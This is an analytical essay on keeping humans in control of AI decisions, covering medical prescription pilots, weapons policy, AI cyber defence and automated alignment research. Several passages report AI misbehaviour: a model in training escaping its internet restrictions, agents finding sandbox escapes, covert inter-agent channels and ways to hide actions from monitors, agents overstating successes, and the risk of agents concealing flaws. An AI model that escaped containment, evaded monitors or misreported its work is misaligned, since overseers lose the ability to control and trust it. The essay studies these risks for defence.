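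If the hospital banned AI from life-and-death decisions for fear of power-seeking, it would remove the scan reader but leave the AI administrator in place. The scan reader could still gain more opportunities to seek power if every hospital came to depend on it and stopped training radiologists. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how extensive delegation might gradually erode people's influence without any sudden disaster, though they add that delegation alone doesn't do this as long as people can still replace the system.

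Military work combines high stakes with high opportunity, because a system that controls weapons makes life-and-death decisions and the weapons are a form of power.

### Nuclear and other weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). A White House transcript shows that an American official told reporters the two countries had never made this statement before. WBHM's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* reports that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the statement an important first step in addressing a long-term strategic risk.

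The statement covers the decision to use the weapons but does not rule out AI in the work that leads up to it. A president who launched missiles because an AI system had reported an incoming attack would have made the decision himself, but on the system's evidence.

The rule exists because a mistaken launch could kill millions of people and nobody could undo it. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. He was right, and he could correct the system's error because he had a reason to doubt it that came from outside the system.

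Human control slows a response somewhat, and missiles take only about half an hour to fly between continents. But a country with missile submarines can retaliate after an attack, so it gains little from responding instantly. Both governments could therefore accept the rule without giving up much, so their acceptance is weak evidence that they would agree to a rule that made them give up more.

The rule was harder to agree on for conventional weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei argued that current models weren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for defence. When the talks failed, the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk,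 and Anthropic sued.

Anthropic excluded this use mainly because of reliability, so it could in principle lift the exclusion once the evidence improved. The Pentagon objected to a supplier deciding how the armed forces may use what they buy. Allowing the use could have large military value in some situations. A drone that needs a person's approval to attack can't attack once jamming cuts its radio link, and a person may be too slow to stop a large number of incoming drones. Outsiders can't easily estimate how often this would matter. Even if one company refuses, an army can look for another supplier.

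### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has tried a more gradual approach. In January 2026 it let the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. State and federal law don't technically allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled it wouldn't intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how a renewal works:

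1. The patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The system checks the details against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it refers her to a doctor.
3. It asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs and changes in her health.
4. It approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days, or refers her to a doctor.

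The system may renew prescriptions only for 192 listed drugs. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point. Doctors review every decision for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy, and for the next 1,000 patients after it does. They then review 5–10% of renewals each month.

Doctronic argues for the pilot on the basis that renewals are routine and doctors are scarce. All but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. Opponents had procedural as well as medical objections. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement too late, and 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal, according to the Utah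 Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the reviewer wanted more information, another doctor looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. Doctors considered 31% of the system's clinical referrals overly cautious. The sample was small and the doctors worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review.

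About three months into the pilot, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic used a published framework for rating medical risk to assess disagreements between its system and the reviewing doctors, and rated them minor-to-moderate risk at worst. Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities when they tried to misuse the system.

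A clean record this short can't rule out rare harm. If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously wrong and each patient renewed one drug, the chance of seeing no serious error would be 78% among the first 250 patients and 29% among all 1,250. If the system then handled 20,000 renewals a month at the same error rate, about 20 would be seriously wrong, and a 5% sample would include only one of them on average.

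The early limits also postpone much of the benefit. While a doctor approves everything, patients wait and doctors save less time. The state had only anecdotes about the remaining advantages, such as help at any hour and in several languages, because it had planned to measure most benefits in later phases.

Utah nevertheless widened the decisions open to AI. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to write first prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026). Doctors check the first 100 patients' prescriptions in advance, the next 400 patients' afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. The review period is shorter than Doctronic's, which is reasonable if the worst likely result is a rash. The licensing board, which Nolla had met before the launch, chose a doctor to oversee the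 reviews. Two other pilots cover prescription refills and pelvic-floor therapy, and those companies need written approval before they reduce human oversight.

### Jobs and public services

The EU's AI Act treats many systems that affect employment and access to public services as high-risk. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer.

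The duty doesn't generally require a person to make each decision. An employer could let a system rank thousands of applicants while trained staff monitored the rankings and corrected them. But for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, two people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties were to apply from August 2026. An amendment has moved them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The delay gives companies more time to prepare and makes job applicants wait at least 16 months longer for the protection.

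California went further in September 2026, when it banned employers from firing people on the decision of AI alone. Someone who is fired can lose her home, and she may want to explain circumstances missing from the employer's data. People also consider a decision less fair when an official delegates it entirely to AI than when the official stays involved, according to research by Diebel and colleagues (2025) cited by Safin and Balta.

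The value lost by keeping AI out depends on how many decisions there are. If a firm dismisses 200 people a year and a manager spends three hours on each case, the work takes 600 hours, or about a third of a full-time job. Spending three minutes on each of 100,000 job applications would take the same firm 5,000 hours. The firm can therefore spare the time for a manager to consider every dismissal properly, but it will be tempted to hurry through the applications.

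### Whether a human signature improves the decision

All of these rules assume that a person will notice when AI is wrong. Suppose a system errs in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer catches a share *c* of those errors, but also overrules a share *w* of the correct answers. The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *c* is the share of errors the reviewer catches, and *w* is the share of correct answers the reviewer wrongly overrules. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors, about the rate in Yan's experiment with a simulated agent, and wrongly overrules 5% of correct answers. Review would then cut a 10% error rate to 8.5% but raise a 1% error rate to about 5.4%. As a system improves, its reviewers have to become much more selective about overruling it to avoid making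 the results worse.

With the more accurate system, this reviewer wrongly overrules about eight correct answers for every error caught. That is still worthwhile if overruling a correct renewal means a phone call and missing a wrong one means a hospital stay, but not if both mistakes are equally serious. Utah's reviewers may be making a similar trade. They questioned 9% of the recommended renewals, and a second doctor agreed with the system in about two-thirds of those cases.

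Controlled experiments give little support to the idea that a person reliably improves on good AI. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and combinations did better when the person alone was more accurate than the AI. Most of the AI systems tested were much weaker than today's.

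*GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 92 doctors worked through written cases about how to manage patients. Doctors with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, but did no better than GPT-4 alone.

Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested over-reliance directly in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. They gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with a model's advice, and planted errors in the advice on three of the cases for half of the doctors. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others, even though all the doctors had taken a course on using AI. The trial was small, and doctors may take more care with a real patient. In both trials, AI advised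 the doctors rather than making decisions for them to approve, so the results apply most directly to advice-only use.

Limiting an AI system to giving advice can slow decisions without adding much safety if reviewers rarely overrule it. The system keeps most of its opportunity to steer the outcome, while each decision waits for a person to sign off. The signature could also hide the problem by making that person appear responsible. As with the approval fatigue found in software work, the value of the review depends on whether the reviewer has the time and knowledge to disagree.

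A hospital could make disagreement more likely by having doctors record their own view before they see the system's. This protects their judgement but gives up most of the time the system would save. The hospital could also test its reviewers by slipping in cases with known errors, as airports do when they show security staff images of bags containing fake weapons. If the reviewers caught few of the planted errors, the hospital would know that their review gave patients little protection.

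### The lives lost by waiting

Keeping AI out of a decision can lead to more deaths if AI makes fewer fatal mistakes than people do. Matt Pavelle, who co-founded Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicine as prescribed, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting prescriptions. Taken at face value, that is about 37,500 deaths a year, or about 375 in Utah if the state has its share by population. Easier renewals could prevent only some of them, because Pavelle's figure includes people who can't afford the drug. He also has a product to sell. But preventing even a tenth of Utah's share would save 37 people a year, and their lives matter as much as those lost to bad renewals.

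The reply is that copies of an AI system can fail together, as the copies of the shopping agent could. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated across whole institutions that rely on shared models. Doctors make shared mistakes too, as American doctors did when they overprescribed opioids, but that harm built up over years.

Suppose doctors make a million decisions a year and 1 in 10,000 is fatally wrong, causing 100 deaths. An AI system that halved the rate would save 50 lives a year. If a shared fault could kill 5,000 people before anyone stopped it, the system would still save lives on balance as long as the annual chance of such a fault was below 50/5,000, or 1%. If the state introduced each update in one region at a time, so that a fault could kill at most 500 people, that threshold would rise to 10%. The danger of correlated error is therefore a good reason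 to limit how far a fault can spread, and it justifies a ban only where nobody can limit the spread.

Suppose automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons saved 1,000 lives a year on average, and a mistaken launch would kill 10 million people. Automation would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a mistaken launch by less than 1 in 10,000 a year. To show with 95% confidence that the chance was that low, a country would need about 30,000 years without a mistaken launch.

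## Whether defence needs AI with wide access

A country loses very little by keeping AI out of its launch decisions, but it might lose much more by restricting the AI systems that defend it, especially if somebody else is building dangerous ones. Some writers on AI risk think a weak or closely confined system could never defend against those. If they are right, careful developers who keep their systems narrow would still be exposed to the systems that careless developers build.

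### The argument for a pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute, set out this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). The institute has since become the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and MIRI hosts a later edition. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Yudkowsky reasons as follows:

1. AI chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. Two years after one developer can build a system capable of destroying the world, five others will be able to.
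2. A careful developer can make its own system safe by making it weak, but this doesn't stop the others. A sponge is also very safe, Yudkowsky remarks.
3. Somebody must therefore use a powerful system to prevent everyone else from building a dangerous one. He calls this a pivotal act.
4. No weak system can perform such an act. If one could, people could probably do the job already, and nobody has managed to name a suitable job.
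5. A system strong enough to do it would rely on plans that people couldn't have devised. People therefore couldn't work out all the effects of a plan before carrying it out.

His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, but offers it as a slight overestimate of the power required. He adds that a system couldn't practise the task by failing a million times, as it can with a harmless one, because people would notice a failed attempt. The system would have to do something far more dangerous than anything in its training, and do it safely the first time.

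The fourth step is the most doubtful, because some jobs are well understood but too expensive for people to do, such as reading tens of millions of lines of code for mistakes. An AI system could do these jobs because it is fast and cheap, even if it isn't especially clever. Yudkowsky could reply that fixing software won't stop a rival from building AGI. Cyber defence therefore can't settle his whole argument, but it can test the parts about whether useful defence requires dangerous access and whether people can check the work.

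### Many smaller contributions

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that powerful AI might well disempower humanity, and that an agreement not to build it would be very hard to reach. But he thinks no single act has to be pivotal. AI systems could reduce the danger by helping with alignment research, by demonstrating the risk convincingly, and by using up opportunities that a hostile system might otherwise take to grow. For example, on this view, fixing a flaw in widely used software removes one way for a hostile system to spread.

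Christiano expects AI to become very useful before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He thinks developers will train systems on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine them in large projects alongside many people. He also thinks that in almost every field of research, checking an answer is much easier than producing it. He considers the pivotal act dangerous, because a developer with enough power to destroy the world's chips could also impose a new political order, and governments would respond accordingly. He presents most of these points as judgements, with little argument.

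In *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, Vanessa Kosoy prefers the term "AI defense system", which leaves open what form the defence takes. She still thinks it would require aligned AI of considerable ability. Carlsmith similarly expects that people will need help from AI to block strategies that AI can think of but no person would. But he thinks many narrower or weaker systems could provide this help. The most promising ones would be too weak to disempower humanity, given the precautions around them, but strong enough to greatly improve humanity's defences.

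Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours spreading the work of defence more widely. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he urged people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, including vaccines, air filters and software that programmers can prove correct. Many separate groups can develop these, so nobody needs overwhelming power, but the work may take too long. In a January 2025 follow-up, Buterin discussed giving people longer to prepare through an emergency measure that would cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

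Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagree about how much time will separate useful AI from overwhelming AI. Thousands of small improvements can accumulate over several years, but most of them will come too late if a sudden jump in ability leaves only a few weeks.

### Five stages of cyber defence

Defending software involves several jobs, and they require very different access.

| Stage | What the AI system needs | Is an isolated copy enough? |
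|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw | The program's code | Yes |
| Confirm it | A running copy to attack | Yes |
| Write a fix | The code and its tests | Yes |
| Deploy the fix | Permission to change software that people are using | No |
| Respond to an attack | Live records of activity, and power to block accounts or traffic | Only for practice |

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested the first three stages in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, seven teams entered systems that worked without human help on programs in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and fixed 43. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers hadn't planted. Because the organisers knew what most of the flaws were, they could judge the fixes more easily than an ordinary maintainer could.

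OpenAI has since done this on a much larger scale. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), it ran an unreleased model on the Linux kernel in mid-October 2026. The kernel is the core of an operating system used in phones, cloud services and supercomputers, and has more than 40 million lines of code.

1. One group of agents chose the parts that mattered most for security, about 7% of the code.
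2. A second group found 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours.
3. A third group reproduced 1,724 of them in isolated virtual machines, which are simulated computers, within 30 hours.
4. Other agents showed that 948 distinct flaws could give an ordinary user full control of a test machine. The system also wrote a fix for each.
5. Security researchers reviewed every attack, fix and severity rating before sending anything to the kernel's maintainers.

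The run cost about $1.2 million, or $1,279 for each of the 948 flaws. By the end of the 10-day scan and manual analysis, maintainers had fixed 61 of the flaws, about 6%. That is fast for volunteers and companies receiving hundreds of reports at once, but the agents had found and reproduced the flaws in less than two days.

This division of work combines many small tasks and quick tests into a large project, much as Christiano predicted. The run is also evidence on whether people can check plans they couldn't have devised. In a sample of 166 attacks, OpenAI's researchers found 10 techniques that were new to them and to the outside experts they consulted. They could still confirm that the attacks worked, because a tester can see whether the attacker has gained control of the machine.

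Reviewers still had to be careful about what they had confirmed. In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successes, but 20 of those successes exploited a different flaw from the one assigned. Fixes are harder to check than attacks, because a reviewer has to establish that a fix removes the flaw, doesn't break anything else and doesn't introduce a new flaw, and no single test can show all of this.

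### Where the reports pile up

In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, AI found flaws faster than people could deal with them. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find previously unknown flaws and write attacks that used them. The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic later added about 150 more organisations, the Cloud Security Alliance reports. Anthropic also used its models to search open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and published running totals of the flaws they found.

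| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports fixed | 6% | 12% |

The first row overstates the number of real flaws because it counts candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone had assessed it. By May, Anthropic and outside firms had reviewed 1,752 of the candidates that Claude rated as serious. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be as serious as Claude had rated them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic warns Claude Mythos Preview finds bugs faster than developers can patch*.

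The number of fixes is also in dispute. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 on its dashboard, but its public ledger lists 217. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security researcher Patrick Garrity, uses the lower figure to argue that the project has failed. The ledger may be out of date, since Anthropic updates it in infrequent batches. Garrity has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

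Even the higher figure implies a long wait. Maintainers fixed 532 flaws in the 164 days between the two dates, or a little over three a day. At that rate, the 4,458 reported flaws not known to be fixed would take almost four years to clear, even if Anthropic reported no more. Some may turn out to be duplicates or mistakes, which would shorten the list, but someone would still have to check them.

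Anthropic blames the delay on a shortage of people. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by early October the company had found more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities but manually reviewed only about 6,000. Fixing the flaws is also slow. Serious ones took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic promises to seek a pace that each project can sustain before sending it large numbers of findings.

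In October, Anthropic launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and assess the results themselves. It also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. Both steps shift the work of checking reports to maintainers without necessarily reducing it. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 published by early November, curl's maintainers had rejected 19, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and left nine undecided. One project can't establish an overall error rate, but maintainers who reject about three reports for every one they confirm will soon want someone else to check the reports first.

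Christiano's claim about checking therefore holds up better for a single finding than for the whole project. Checking a flaw is easier than finding it by hand, but AI has made finding flaws so easy that checking them now takes most of the effort.

### Whether more access would speed up the fixes

An agent could skip the queue if maintainers let it change their software directly. That permission would let it alter programs on millions of computers rather than only propose fixes, and is among the most dangerous anyone could give it. Reviewing only a sample of its changes wouldn't make this safe. If one of 948 fixes contained a deliberate back door and reviewers read a random 10% of them, they would have a 90% chance of missing it. Carlsmith argues more generally that oversight by sampling works poorly when a system needs only a few bad actions to succeed.

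Adding reviewers seems to help without any such risk. Mozilla, which has its own staff, used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a more widely available model, to help fix 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Their flaws may have been less serious or easier to fix. But a company with paid maintainers can act on a report immediately, while a volunteer may have to wait until they have time.

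A fix doesn't protect users until they install it. OpenAI found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February 2026 without realising that it was a security problem, but they didn't release corrected versions until 21 October. Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that Node.js, which uses Brotli, released updates the same day. The next day, outside researchers said they had successfully attacked an older version. Publishing a fix can show attackers where to look, so anyone who delays an update may be worse off than before. An agent with permission to install updates could shorten this delay. An organisation could limit that permission to updates the software's maintainers had already approved, so the agent would never install its own code.

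### Choosing who may use the model

Anthropic and OpenAI have also restricted who can use their models' strongest cyber abilities. This protects the public from human attackers, but it doesn't reduce what a misaligned model could do while working for an approved user. Anthropic said it withheld Mythos Preview from general release because no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It runs a programme that gives approved security professionals less restricted access to its models. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that only a small group of testers would get the full abilities.

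These restrictions give defenders a head start that may not last. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5, which was already available to anyone, came close to Mythos Preview on most of the benchmarks Anthropic cited. The head start also helps only if defenders use it, and after seven months of Project Glasswing, maintainers had fixed about an eighth of the open-source flaws reported to them. A wider release would have let more people find flaws, but maintainers were already receiving more reports than they could handle.

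Garrity found evidence of attacks using only two of the 442 flaws he traced to Anthropic, and he concludes that the company exaggerated the danger. But the number could also be low because maintainers learned of most of the flaws before attackers did, which was the purpose of the project. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and it leaves out any attacks that defenders didn't notice.

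### OpenAI's search of its own defences

OpenAI has used agents to test the barriers around its own models. On 20 September 2026, a model in training found a way around its internet restrictions. In October, the company said that teams of agents running on its most capable cyber models had then looked for weaknesses in its research environments (quoted in ETV Bharat, *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents*, 2026).

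The agents worked on isolated copies of OpenAI's infrastructure. OpenAI gave them code and configuration details, and goals such as reaching an outside server or passing information between environments that should have been separate. The agents found previously unknown flaws, ways out of virtual machines and hidden channels that agents could use to communicate. Business Standard reported that they also found vulnerabilities in almost every internal service that gave them limited internet access. OpenAI said the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. It fixed flaws, tightened its network and resumed training on 1 October.

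All this took place under containment, so it supports the view that confined AI can do valuable defensive work. But even by working on a copy of the containment system, an agent with bad aims would have learned in detail how OpenAI contains its models, and anything it passed to another system could later help a model escape. OpenAI could limit this danger by deleting the agents' notes, closing their sessions and keeping the results out of training data. It couldn't remove the access itself, because agents that knew less about the defences would have tested them less thoroughly.

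A dishonest agent could also leave its best discovery out of its report. Carlsmith warns that AI systems which test an environment might deliberately leave weaknesses in place. OpenAI can verify only the flaws its agents report. Suppose an agent conceals a flaw that each of three other searches has a 70% chance of finding. If the searches are honest and independent, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If all three use copies of the dishonest model, the copies may all conceal it.

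OpenAI could also plant flaws to test the agent, as a hospital could plant errors to test its reviewers. This would catch a careless agent more reliably than a dishonest one, which might report the planted flaws and hide only one real flaw of its choosing.

Outside reviewers offer another check. Diario TI reports that in a trial review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they haven't verified the fixes.

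### Stopping a live attack

Restricted access hinders defence most at the stage of responding to an attack. An isolated copy is no use at this stage, and people are often too slow. In the September incident, OpenAI's monitor detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes, but the automatic stop failed, and a person cancelled the run about two and a half hours later.

Much defensive work only requires reading. Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack by OpenAI's agents in July. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, said in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos* that records of network activity are too much for any one person to handle, and suggested having language models read them continuously. Such a system would see a lot of sensitive information, but it wouldn't need permission to change anything.

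A defender could also let the system stop actions but not start them. A bank might allow its agent to hold a suspicious payment for an hour, but not to send, redirect or cancel one. At one bank in Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview helped block a fraudulent transfer of more than $1.5 million, though it isn't clear from the published accounts whether the model itself could stop the payment.

An agent with the power to stop things can still do damage. If it checks a million payments a day and wrongly holds one in 10,000, it will inconvenience 100 customers a day, which many banks would accept. If it held every payment at once, it could do as much harm as an attacker. The bank could limit how many payments the agent may hold without a person's approval, but a very large attack might involve more payments than that limit allows it to hold.

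### Pandemics

In pandemic defence, too, designing a remedy takes little of the time. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. An AI system that designed it instantly would have saved two days out of about eleven months. Most of that time went on testing the vaccine and preparing to make it. As in the drug company's laboratory, AI could help by predicting which designs will fail.

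The comparison doesn't hold for finding and confirming weaknesses. Nobody can test a vaccine on an isolated copy of the human population, so trials still need volunteers and months of observation. Searching for biological weaknesses is also much more dangerous. OpenAI could send a list of 948 flaws to people able to fix them, but a list of 948 ways to make a virus deadlier might be useful mainly to an attacker, because nobody can update the human immune system as they would software. This is a reason to favour the general defences Buterin recommends. Good air filters reduce the spread of many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified, and a school can install them without giving an AI system access to anything.

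## Whether AI can do alignment research from a restricted position

Air filters and software fixes make the world harder to attack, but making the next AI system safer to build takes alignment research, which looks for ways to give AI systems the aims their designers intend. One plan is to have AI systems that can't overpower people do much of this research, then use their findings to make stronger systems safe. Bengio and colleagues hope Scientist AI could help in this way. The plan requires good research but, unlike a pivotal act, no dramatic action.

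### Strong enough to help and too weak to take over

Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety sweet spot" is the range of capability in which AI systems can help substantially and people can still contain them. Whether a system falls in that range depends on people's precautions as well as its abilities, so a model that a well-guarded laboratory can contain could be too strong for a careless one. If useful research requires a system more capable than people can contain, there is no sweet spot for that research.

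Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), aims for AI that can safely do every intellectual task in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He argues that this is a better goal than having people work out how to align a superintelligence by themselves:

1. Building such a researcher is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could do the second unaided, they could also do the first.
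2. They could then finish the job with its help, probably much faster.
3. If people couldn't align a superintelligence unaided, they might still manage to build the researcher, which could help them do the rest.

Anthropic estimates that AI already does a growing share of the work that makes AI more capable. If safety research is still limited by how fast people work, it could fall far behind that work.

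Carlsmith also expects that any AI able to escape human control could do expert-level alignment research, partly because it would eventually need to solve the alignment problem for itself. Developers would then probably have capable enough researchers for some time before they lost control. But we can't infer from this how long that period would last, and AI may develop dangerous abilities before the ones research needs. The agents that found 948 ways to take over a Linux machine show that AI can be very good at attacking computers before it has a good scientist's judgement.

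He warns that expert-level AI researchers might not be able to solve the problem, however much research they did. People would then have to stop short of superintelligence or find ways to enhance human researchers, for example by running detailed copies of human brains on computers. Automated research could still provide evidence that the problem was this hard, which might persuade governments and companies to stop. The plan could also fail for ordinary reasons, such as too little time, computing power or training data. Alignment is a young field, so it has few examples of excellent work for an AI system to learn from.

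### What the research needs

Much alignment work needs the same inputs as other AI engineering. *Automated AI R and D and AI alignment* lists complex code, computing power and good training data. Some alignment work also requires access to a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights can use them to run the model. The table grades each input by how much unintended power it could give a system. The grades are judgements, and they assume that the system works inside a closed laboratory.

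| Input | Use in research | Opportunity it gives | A possible limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and ideas | Proposing methods and experiments | Low: steering what people study | People choose which ideas to test |
| Code | Running experiments | Low on an isolated computer, higher on shared ones | A fresh, sealed computer for each experiment |
| Computing power | Training and testing many models | Medium: running work nobody approved | A quota for each experiment |
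| Weights of an advanced model | Studying or changing how it works | High: copying it out or weakening its safeguards | Approved measurements only |
| Influence over the next model's training | Writing training data or choosing methods | Very high: passing unwanted aims to a stronger system | Human review and independent tests |

Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than research on making AI more capable. This could change if the long first stage of training produces scheming models, which secretly pursue their own aims. Researchers might then have to repeat that stage many times to learn how to prevent scheming.

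Limiting an AI system's access to weights is easier in early research, when the system can study small open models. Anyone can download those weights, so the system gains nothing by stealing them. Limiting access is harder when people need to know whether a finding holds for their most advanced model. They could run the measurements themselves and return the results to the system, but this would slow down research that depends on trying many small changes.

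Influence over training is the hardest input to contain, because a system could use it while staying within its own restrictions. Suppose a model with no money and no internet connection writes training examples for its successor, and the company later gives that successor a budget, customers and access to its software. If the examples gave the successor an aim that nobody intended, the first model would have affected the world through the successor's permissions. Withholding this influence altogether would also make the research less useful, since its purpose is to change how developers train the next model.

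### Ten problems with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI on alignment problems that a program can score. The ten problems included deception, power-seeking and sycophancy, which means agreeing with users who are wrong. For each one, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to retrain a small open model so that it failed less often. They worked like this:

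1. Four other agents surveyed the published research and wrote a shared summary.
2. Each automated researcher read the summary and its colleagues' results, searched the web, and chose a method. It described the method in a short paper before it saw any results.
3. An AI monitor read the code and rejected methods that used test data or copied a stronger model's behaviour.
4. The automated researcher trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one data-centre chip.
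5. A separate program scored the model. The automated researcher then began a fresh session with notes from its earlier attempts, and continued for up to 48 hours or until progress stopped.

The agents therefore had considerable freedom within a very small domain. They could change the small model however they liked, but the operating system prevented them from reading the final test data. They also worked in short episodes with a check before each training run, although other AI systems did the checking.

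Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between a model's original score and a perfect score each method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap to 100%. The score for each problem was the geometric mean of the results on three to five tests, which multiplies the n results together and takes the nth root. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none on a third would score zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only the easiest test.

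The agents found methods that reduced each of the ten problems. The leading method for each problem also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues then ran audits in which another AI invented new situations to provoke bad behaviour. The retrained models did better in almost all of these audits.

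Chen and colleagues repeated the search for a cure for sycophancy with one resource removed at a time. Removing internet access had no detectable effect. Removing the literature survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, and stopping the agents from reading each other's results cut it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each comparison rests on single runs, so the evidence is tentative, but it suggests that a laboratory could collect the papers in advance and disconnect its agents from the internet with little loss of performance. Isolating the agents from one another might reduce performance more, although it would also make it harder for them to coordinate on something nobody wanted.

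### The comparison with people

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety to propose methods. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

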